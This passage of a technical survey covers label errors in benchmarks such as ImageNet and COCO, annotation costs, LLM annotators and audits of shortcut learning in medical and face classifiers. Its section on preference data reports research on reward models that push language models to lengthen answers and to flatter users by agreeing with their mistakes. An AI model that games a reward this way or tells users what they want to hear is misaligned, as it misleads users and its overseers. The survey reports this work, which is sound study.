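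The flags may not match human judgement on ordinary data either. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors that confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular collections of images, text and audio. Five online workers checked each flagged example and chose the recorded label, the suggested alternative, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label alone.

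| Data set | Examples checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
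| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples. They confirmed an average of 51% of the flags across the ten collections. Some confirmed errors had no obvious correction. A majority of workers preferred the suggested label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. For the rest, they chose both labels, chose neither or failed to agree.

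Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, some flagged and some not, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each instead of the workers' five. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the others. Because confident learning had flagged only 11% of ImageNet, these rates imply that it caught about 24% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correctly labeled images. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true share of errors was closer to 20% than 6%, though more than half of the errors among unflagged images were images to which both labels applied.

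Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks, but it almost reversed their order on the images with a clear correction. On those images, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic mistakes in the labels. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test set if such errors made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

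The way these images were selected may exaggerate the reversal. The flags and suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, so an image could enter the group only if that network favoured a different label and people agreed with it. This helps ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and networks that make similar predictions.

### Relabelling ImageNet

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Using suggestions from several models, seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that someone would notice immediately. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contained nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images contained objects from more than one class.

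The new labels raised the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 percentage points, but general-purpose models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6 points. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, because any of an image's valid labels now counts as correct. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, was the most accurate with either set of labels, but some models with similar accuracy changed order. SigLIP2, which learned from captions, was behind EfficientNetV2 with the original labels (85.8% against 87.1%) and slightly ahead with the new ones (88.4% against 88.2%).

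The results also support the idea that networks learn an annotator's mistakes. EVA-02 was more accurate than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, across all the images (91.4% to 77.6%), but less accurate on images whose only valid label differed from the original (35.6% to 46.1%).

Estimates of ImageNet's error rate vary partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new labels with those from a 2020 relabelling. Under the same rule, the two sets of labels gave error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%, and they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

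Guo also examined what happens when researchers build a difficult test from images that networks get wrong. In one experiment, all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers failed on the same 1,892 images, 61% of which had a wrong label. This group included about a fifth of ImageNet's mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of its correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind that a builder of difficult tests would want.

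Wrong labels can mislead an auditor who looks for shortcuts by reviewing a network's mistakes. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the images that a single ResNet-50 had misclassified. An auditor who doesn't check the labels first could mistake a cluster of labelling errors for a weakness in the network.

Label errors are more common in some difficult tests than in others. By the new labels, 32% of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that a network failed to classify, had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A is a similar collection, but people had checked its images after networks failed on them, and one annotator later found errors in about 10%.

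### Missing objects and wrong answers

An object detector must find and name every object in a picture, so the labels used to train or test it can be incomplete as well as wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four widely used collections. This raised the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. In COCO, missing objects amounted to 44.1% of the original number of labels, but 7.3% after the researchers excluded small and uncertain ones.

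New labels for KITTI reversed the ranking of two detectors tested by Penquitt and colleagues, although they describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable. With the original labels, a detector trained on KITTI scored 78.5 out of 100 and Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, scored 29.2. With the new labels, they scored 27.3 and 39.4. The detector trained on KITTI had probably learned to ignore certain areas of the street, as the original annotators did, but the new labels included those areas.

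They also tested automatic ways of finding the errors. The best method simply listed objects that a detector was confident about but the labels did not include. On COCO, it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of the objects it listed were real errors. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse overall on all four collections, although some had worked well in earlier tests with artificial errors.

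Tests for language models have similar faults. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked examples from two tests of translating English into formal logic and found errors in about 42% of each. Correcting the errors raised leading models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. Experts who correct a test can introduce new errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared two corrected versions of 100 mathematics questions and found one disagreement, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

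### Disagreement that is not error

Some examples have no single right label. If six out of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray and four do not, recording "pneumonia" makes the image look as clear as one on which all ten agree. If the test label came from one of these radiologists chosen at random, a network that always gives the majority answer would be marked wrong on this image 40% of the time.

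Soft labels keep this information by recording the share of people who chose each class. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 judgements for every object. The shares broadly matched experts' views, with objects the experts considered clear cases receiving an average of 74% to 84% of the votes. Object detectors' class probabilities matched the votes poorly, even when the detectors had found the right object.

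People disagree especially often when labelling emotion and moral judgement. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) proposes checking these labels by showing a language model an example with its label, then asking it to label the example again. If the model doesn't repeat the label, the method treats the label as doubtful and can replace it with the model's answer. This may correct careless mistakes, but it could also remove a minority's reasonable interpretation because the model's answer differs.

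### Who labels, and how they are asked

Showing annotators a proposed class can change their answers. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators usually saw a proposed class and could accept it or choose another. When the researchers withheld the proposal for some objects, that class's share of the votes fell by an average of 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen items and 7.0 points for the PASCAL VOC photographs, but there was no such effect for KITTI. The checks of ImageNet labels may have a similar bias, because the annotators saw suggestions from models.

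The context annotators are given can affect their labels as much as the answer proposed to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets. These classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author was African American. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. A network trained on the original labels would learn the annotators' misunderstanding, and the resulting errors would count as correct on a test set labeled by the same annotators.

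Individual annotators also leave recognisable patterns in the data they write. Mor Geva and colleagues, in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), found that language models did better when the input identified who had written each example. The models often did worse on examples by people who had written none of the training data. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. A random split usually puts the same people's work in both, which hides any drop in performance on new annotators' examples.

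### Preferences and reward models

Developers also use human judgements to train the language models behind chatbots. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, usually by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

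A small bias in annotators' choices can have a large effect. Suppose they prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The language model can then raise its reward on every request by writing more, whether or not the extra text helps.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the increase in reward during such training came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from learned reward models. Longer answers may often have been better, or the evaluations may have favored length, as the annotators did. To separate these explanations, an auditor could compare answers of the same length, or check how often length alone predicts the annotators' choice, as in the half-input test.

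Reward models can also learn to favour flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one.

Other faults in preference data are plain errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for them with a technique from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. It applied the technique to 114 models' answers to seven sets of preference and multiple-choice questions. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Such errors can spread, because developers reuse old test questions in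 new tests and in the training data for reward models. Correcting them would not remove a bias towards length or flattery, because in those cases the labels accurately record what the annotators chose.

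## What labelled data costs

People have to spend time giving second opinions on doubtful labels, adding group labels, and building test sets with enough rare cases. The amount of this work a developer can pay for limits what a network can learn and what an auditor can check.

### Crowd-sourced image labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how researchers labelled ImageNet. They searched the web for pictures of each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the object. At least ten people voted on a first sample from each class, and their level of agreement determined how many votes the other pictures needed. A picture might need five votes for Burmese cats, but far fewer for cats in general. The researchers found only five errors in 1,500 test images. Later audits found many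 more, perhaps partly because accepting a proposed label is easier than choosing among 1,000.

In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) repeated the voting step in December 2021 for all 1,281,167 training images, with one worker per image. They paid $1.50 for ten pages of 48 images each. The median time for the ten pages was nine minutes, or 1.13 seconds per image. The total was $24,365 including Amazon's fee, or 1.9 cents per training image. Ten workers per image would have cost about $240,000. In the first round, the workers selected only 71.8% of the images that the original annotators had accepted, which shows why one vote is not enough.

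Labelling everything in a picture takes longer. Han and colleagues asked workers to mark which of COCO's 80 classes appeared in each photograph. This took 36.3 seconds and cost 12 cents per photograph, and a single worker found only 61.9% of the classes present. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) had used eight workers per image for this step.

Marking an object's location adds time. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports that one COCO object takes 7 seconds to box and 79.2 seconds to outline. In *What's the Point* (2015), a single click on an object took 2.4 seconds. For a large street scene, *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) gives 90 minutes for labelling every pixel and about three minutes for boxes and simple tags.

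Annotators can sometimes draw boxes instead of outlines. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) estimates that its method for outlining trees used 300 hours of annotators' time, compared with 4,311 for a standard network trained on outlines. The method was also more accurate than that network. Checking a box is quicker than drawing one, so for ImageNet one worker drew each box, a second checked it, and a third looked for objects that still had no box. In a test on ten classes, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

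### Specialists and language-model data

Medical labels often require several specialists per case. In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease on 128,175 retinal photographs. Members of a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times, for a total of at least 384,525 readings. At one minute each, those readings would take about 6,400 hours.

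Recent projects that collected expert answers for language models give some idea of prices. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $75 to revise or evaluate 80 questions and answers, or 94 cents each. In China, *LexPilot* (2026) paid $15 an hour to annotators with master's degrees in law and $7 an hour to undergraduates, who wrote about ten legal enquiries an hour. For *OpenCUA* (2025), people recorded themselves doing 22,000 tasks on a computer, which took six months and cost about $20,000, or 91 cents per task.

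*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that choosing the better of two chatbot answers costs $1.30 per comparison. The estimate comes from the cost of a 2022 project, so it is not a current market rate. All these projects were academic, and AI companies may pay much more for specialists.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer needs labels for 100,000 images and pays the same rates as Han and colleagues, which were 1.9 cents per label or, for tasks priced by time, $12 an hour including the fee. Suppose also that a group label for a hospital's tag costs the same as a class label.

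| Labels for each image | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One class label | $1,900 |
| Three class labels | $5,700 |
| One class label and one group label | $3,800 |
| Three class labels and one group label | $7,600 |
| One class label and a box around the object (7 seconds) | $4,200 |
| One class label and an outline of the object (80 seconds) | $28,600 |

If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three workers is right 89.6% of the time. The gain is smaller if the workers tend to make the same mistakes.

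If specialists had to assign the class labels at the *KoBLEX* price of 94 cents per label, one label per example would cost about $94,000 and three would cost about $281,000. Crowd workers could still look for the tag for $1,900, so the group label would add 2% to the $94,000 total.

### Finding enough rare cases

To find 100 examples of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data, an auditor has to label about 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 random examples. This gives about an even chance of reaching 100. A 95% chance requires labelling about 11,700.

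If a network is right on 80 of 100 examples from a subgroup, the 95% margin of error is still about 8 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 examples from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, an auditor would need to label about 40,000 random examples to get them. Labelling only 1,000 would yield about ten from the subgroup and, at the same accuracy, a margin of about 25 points.

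Having crowd workers screen the images first can save money. For $190, they could check 10,000 X-rays for the tag, and specialists would then diagnose only the tagged ones. But if workers wrongly report a tag on 1% of the 9,900 untagged images, they will add 99 false cases to the 100 real ones, so someone has to check the results.

Researchers often avoid this problem by testing on data with plenty of rare cases. Delzer and Bender point out that many of the original tests of repair methods did this, which made the methods look more practical than they are when such cases are scarce.

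### What cheaper labels leave out

A single label does not show whether other people would have disagreed. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked six crowd workers whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56% to 69% of those about contested ones. The 3,800 training comments had one annotator each, so a label on a contested topic depended heavily on who read the comment. The researchers could measure the disagreement only because they had paid for three or six labels on each of another 1,200 comments.

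Medical researchers often save money by having a program extract labels from radiologists' written reports. CheXpert, released in 2019, contains 224,316 chest X-rays labelled by such a program. Radiologists labelled its test set by hand, but that set covers only 500 studies, so a subgroup making up 1% of patients would have about five studies.

Extracted labels can be wrong in systematic ways. A radiologist may not mention a condition that the patient's doctor already knows about, and the developers may then treat it as absent. A network can learn this pattern, and a test set with labels from the same program won't reveal it. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner examined ChestX-ray14, another collection with extracted labels, and found that the share of positive labels that matched the visible findings was mostly 10% to 30% lower than its documentation stated.

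### Pay, screening and instructions

Higher pay doesn't necessarily make labels more accurate. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people did more work when they earned more per task, but did not do it more accurately.

How annotators are recruited can affect the cost of labels more than the advertised price does. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples to judge whether "they" was singular or plural. The study discarded many of their answers but still had to pay for them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were right 80.8% of the time, so 100 correct answers cost about $85. The paper's calculation that crowd workers were cheaper per correct answer seems to leave out the discarded answers. With those included, crowd workers would have cost more than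 the students even if every usable answer had been correct.

Clearer questions can improve labels at almost no extra cost. Hakimi and colleagues first asked annotators for one overall judgement of hostility, and agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale.

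Han and colleagues changed the cursor to a red circle and asked workers to click on the object itself when selecting a picture. The share of clicks that landed on the object rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, with almost no increase in working time. Training a network to predict these click positions as well as the class raised its ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points and slightly reduced its reliance on backgrounds.

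### Active learning

In active learning, a program trains a network on a few labelled examples, then selects the unlabelled examples that seem most informative, often those for which the network's predictions are least certain. People label these examples, and the program retrains the network.

*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) reports that a network for designing car parts explained 96% of the variation in the test data after training on 15,000 selected examples, whereas it needed 30,000 random ones to do the same. But the advantage depended on the measure, since the best actively trained network had a larger average error than the best one trained on random examples.

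Better random sampling can remove active learning's advantage. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 networks to outline organs and tumours in 3D scans. Every active-learning method beat plain random sampling, which often selects empty background, but none reliably beat random sampling adjusted to include enough of the relevant structures. In *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026) describe a method that balances the classes and adds randomness to the early choices. They report that it generally beat the improved random sampling across 24 settings and worked on four new data sets without further adjustment.

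Hakimi and colleagues found no reliable benefit from active learning on TikTok comments, although a language model had already filtered out irrelevant ones, which left less room for improvement. A developer can't easily check how much active learning would save on a new task, because comparing methods means paying for several sets of labels.

Active learning could also leave a shortcut undiscovered. If a network confidently predicts arthritis for every tagged X-ray, a program that selects uncertain examples for labelling is unlikely to select tagged images of healthy knees. The selected examples also aren't a random sample, so an auditor still needs a separate test set.

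### Weak supervision and pre-training

Weak supervision replaces individual labels with rules, such as "a message containing 'lost card' is about a missing card". A program applies many rules, combines their outputs into labels and trains a network on them. In *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), a study at Google, matching this approach took roughly 80,000 hand labels on one task and 12,000 on another.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found that many successful methods for training networks on labels generated by rules also depended on hand labels, which researchers had used to choose settings. Training directly on those hand labels gave better results in almost all cases on eight data sets. For most classification tasks, ten hand-labelled examples per class were enough to do better. Without any hand labels, the trained networks were no more accurate than the rules.

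Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that those tasks were too easy. Models trained on hand labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match weak supervision on banking enquiries with 77 classes and on product reviews with 31. The two findings are closer than they appear, since 1,000 labels are about 13 per class for the banking task and 32 for the reviews. Weak supervision had a clearer advantage in finding unfair contract terms, where training on all 200 available hand labels still produced worse results.

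A network may learn the rules as shortcuts, such as detecting the phrase "lost card" instead of using the meaning of the whole message. Zhu and colleagues found that further training on examples that contradict the rules reduced this bias.

Pre-training on unlabelled data lets a network learn general visual patterns before it sees any labels. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), Ting Chen and colleagues reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and only 1% of the labels. At 1.9 cents each, those labels would cost about $240. The saving is somewhat smaller than it looks, because people had already selected the "unlabelled" images to show particular classes. Kang and colleagues' mixed results from removing patches also suggest that pre-training doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts.

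### Language models as annotators

Language models can label text for much less than people, but the price depends on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labels from three crowd workers cost about £0.41 per example. The paper estimates at most $0.0025 for a model running on the researchers' own computers and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Hakimi and colleagues paid about 0.1 cents per comment for labels from GPT-5.2. They trained four kinds of text classifier on either these labels or human ones, then tested them against the majority views of human annotators. With 3,800 training labels, three kinds did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human ones, and the fourth did better with GPT-5.2's. With 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, three of the four beat the versions trained on 3,800 human labels.

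The reported cost of the larger set, labelled by GPT-5.2, is $28, compared with $316 for the human labels. However, the $316 estimate divides the cost of the whole study evenly among 5,000 comments, although some had several annotators. Dividing by the 8,150 individual judgements instead gives about $194 for the 3,800 single labels, so the GPT-5.2 labels cost about one-seventh as much in total, rather than one-eleventh.

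The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderator who reviews only low-confidence predictions would therefore miss more errors. GPT-5.2 also labelled comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did.

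Banerjee and colleagues compared human preference data with synthetic data, which consisted of pairs of answers that language models had written and judged. The synthetic data cost one or two cents per pair. With budgets up to $1,000, it did at least as well as human data. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models became more helpful than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but none became better at summarising. A language model judged these results, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the models that made the synthetic data. In a small check on helpfulness, it agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time.

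Smaller models can be much worse annotators. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For film reviews, the models' labels were almost as useful as human ones. But for political manifestos, classifiers trained on the larger model's labels were 71.5% accurate, against 83.6% with human labels, and did especially badly on rare classes. Adding more labels does not remove an annotator's systematic errors, because the classifier learns to copy them more precisely. Accuracy rose to 81.6% when the model labelled each text several times and people labelled the texts where its answers changed.

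Several studies have examined systematic errors in labels produced by language models. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some models avoided labelling text as harmful while others applied that label too often, and all three models softened strong political opinions. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that choosing the model with the best accuracy score did not reduce bias. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) studied Bengali social media and found that when a language model overused default categories, classifiers trained on its labels did too, whatever their design.

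These errors matter when an auditor uses a language model to add group labels and then tests whether accuracy differs between groups. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 social science hypotheses using labels from 18 models. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and wording the instructions carefully made little difference. Tests using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for tests that mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The corrections reduced false positives but made the tests miss many more real differences.

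## Case reports and audits of systems in use

Case reports describe unintended shortcuts and unequal error rates in research models and commercial products. Experiments with planted flaws instead test whether an audit can find a known shortcut.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues had no reason to suspect their two PASCAL VOC classifiers, since both were very accurate on horses. They first noticed a sign of a problem when they compared the classifiers' LRP heat maps of the same photograph. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. The researchers looked through the collection and found that these tags were distinctive of the horse pictures.

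Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened this classifier's prediction but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Padding the aeroplane pictures differently strongly affected the deep network's output, which confirmed that it relied on the padding, as the SpRAy analysis had suggested. Both classifiers were research models, so the main practical result was a warning about a public data set.

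### Hospitals and scanners

Zech and colleagues became suspicious of their pneumonia network when it did worse at a third hospital system. The network also had an AUC of 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 0.733 on those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the two systems that had supplied its training data, but 0.931 on the two sets together. It could only have done better on the combined set by ranking one hospital's patients above the other's.

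To confirm this, they trained the network on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The second column below shows the AUC calculated from ranking patients by hospital alone.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two systems | Network, third system |
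|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the same two systems, which is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain that the shortcut also made the network worse elsewhere, because the third system had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest AUC there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819).

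Heat maps later showed that a network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was responding to a metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians place on the patient. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because the network could also identify the hospital from many other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

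Training on a single hospital's images doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common, without making a mistake. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking at the images, that the emergency department's scanners stored them with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on data from a variety of hospitals.

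Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for confounding in hip X-rays. They trained networks on 17,587 images to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital procedure. The networks predicted the model of scanner with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

They then tested the fracture predictions on matched groups of patients with and without fractures. Matching patient traits lowered the AUC to 0.67, and matching hospital details as well lowered it to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because matched patients are harder to tell apart. Even so, the result suggests that the network had learned little about fractures. The audit required only hospital records and a carefully chosen test set.

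### Machines of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound they produce. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model because scanners had caused shortcuts in other kinds of imaging. The machines differed in laser energy, sensor noise and broken sensors.

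The researchers corrected the visible differences in scans of 295 people from two of the machines, but a network could still identify perfectly which machine had made each scan (AUC 1.0). The network's AUC was 0.98 when it was given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, photographed at several wavelengths.

They then trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, and varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data. At a correlation of 0, knowing the machine doesn't help predict the diagnosis, while at 1 or −1 it is enough to predict it perfectly. The networks were already biased at a correlation of 0.25, which means that the machine and the diagnosis match in 62.5% of cases if the groups are of equal size. At correlations of 1 and −1, the networks' predictions depended only on the machine, and their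 heat maps highlighted an arc of electronic noise. Networks trained on balanced data showed no notable bias.

The experimenters chose the correlations, although the differences between the machines were natural. The published patient counts imply a correlation of only about 0.05 in the scans as originally collected. A small study could easily have a larger one by chance. If 50 patients were assigned to two machines at random, the correlation would reach 0.25 in either direction about 8% of the time. The two machines were slightly different versions of the same scanner model, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

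### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

In 2020, many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington built a model representative of those in dozens of these studies, then made small changes to it. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models in all. They began looking for shortcuts after seeing performance drop on new data sets.

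*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* uses heat maps and counterfactual images to audit models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. These pointed to features outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the models' predictions. The paper traces the problem to how developers assembled the data. Many took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any trace of the collection predicted the label almost perfectly.

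At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but CLP Magazine reports that it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

A drop in a network's performance on new data can come from an unlucky division of the data as well as from a learned shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 network whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. One check for an unlucky division was to redraw the training set 200 times.

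### Skin lesions

DeGrave, Lee and colleagues later audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), dermatologists working with them compared photographs with generated counterfactual versions and described the differences. No particular fault had prompted the audit, and the dermatologists did not need to know in advance what to look for.

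Some of the differences in the generated images were features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, should have no bearing on the diagnosis. An image generator can change several things at once, so an auditor should treat each difference as only a possible influence on the model until they have tested it by changing it alone.

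### Race in medical images

Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. Their paper, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The researchers could not find the cue. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases with an AUC of 0.61, so neither could account for the result. Heat maps did not single out any part of the body. The networks still did well after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays. Because nobody can identify the cue, an auditor can't remove it, so the tests that confirmed the horse tag can't be used here.

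As with a linear probe, these results do not show that diagnostic networks use the information, but later evidence suggests that some do. MIT's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* describes race, gender and age as shortcuts that imaging models tend to use. In the underlying 2024 study, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded these traits most strongly also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups. Retraining reduced the gaps on patients like those in the training data, but the gaps often returned at other hospitals.

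### Face classifiers

An auditor can measure unequal performance without knowing its cause. *AI in Medicine* (Schroeder, 2026), an article from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarizes the concern about unequal performance in its headline, "Accurate, But Not for Everyone".

The best-known audit of this kind began when Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, found that face-detection software did not recognise her face until she put on a white mask. For *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by gender and skin type. They submitted the photographs to three companies' gender classifiers, so the audit needed only black-box access.

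The classifiers were wrong on at most 0.8% of men with lighter skin but up to 34.7% of women with darker skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three products and on products from two other companies. The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
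| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

In the second audit, the companies from the first had considerably lower error rates than before, while the two added companies had error rates close to those the first audit had exposed. This suggests that publicity helped, although the companies may have had other reasons to update their products. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so the companies could have tuned their classifiers to do well on them. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the gender feature.

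### Missed diagnoses and misleading labels

In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured under-diagnosis by chest X-ray classifiers, which is the share of patients with a disease whom a classifier labels as having no finding. The rate was higher for several groups with poorer access to care, including women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing tool for clinical risk models, notes that the rates were highest for people in more than one such group, even where the overall AUC was above 0.90.

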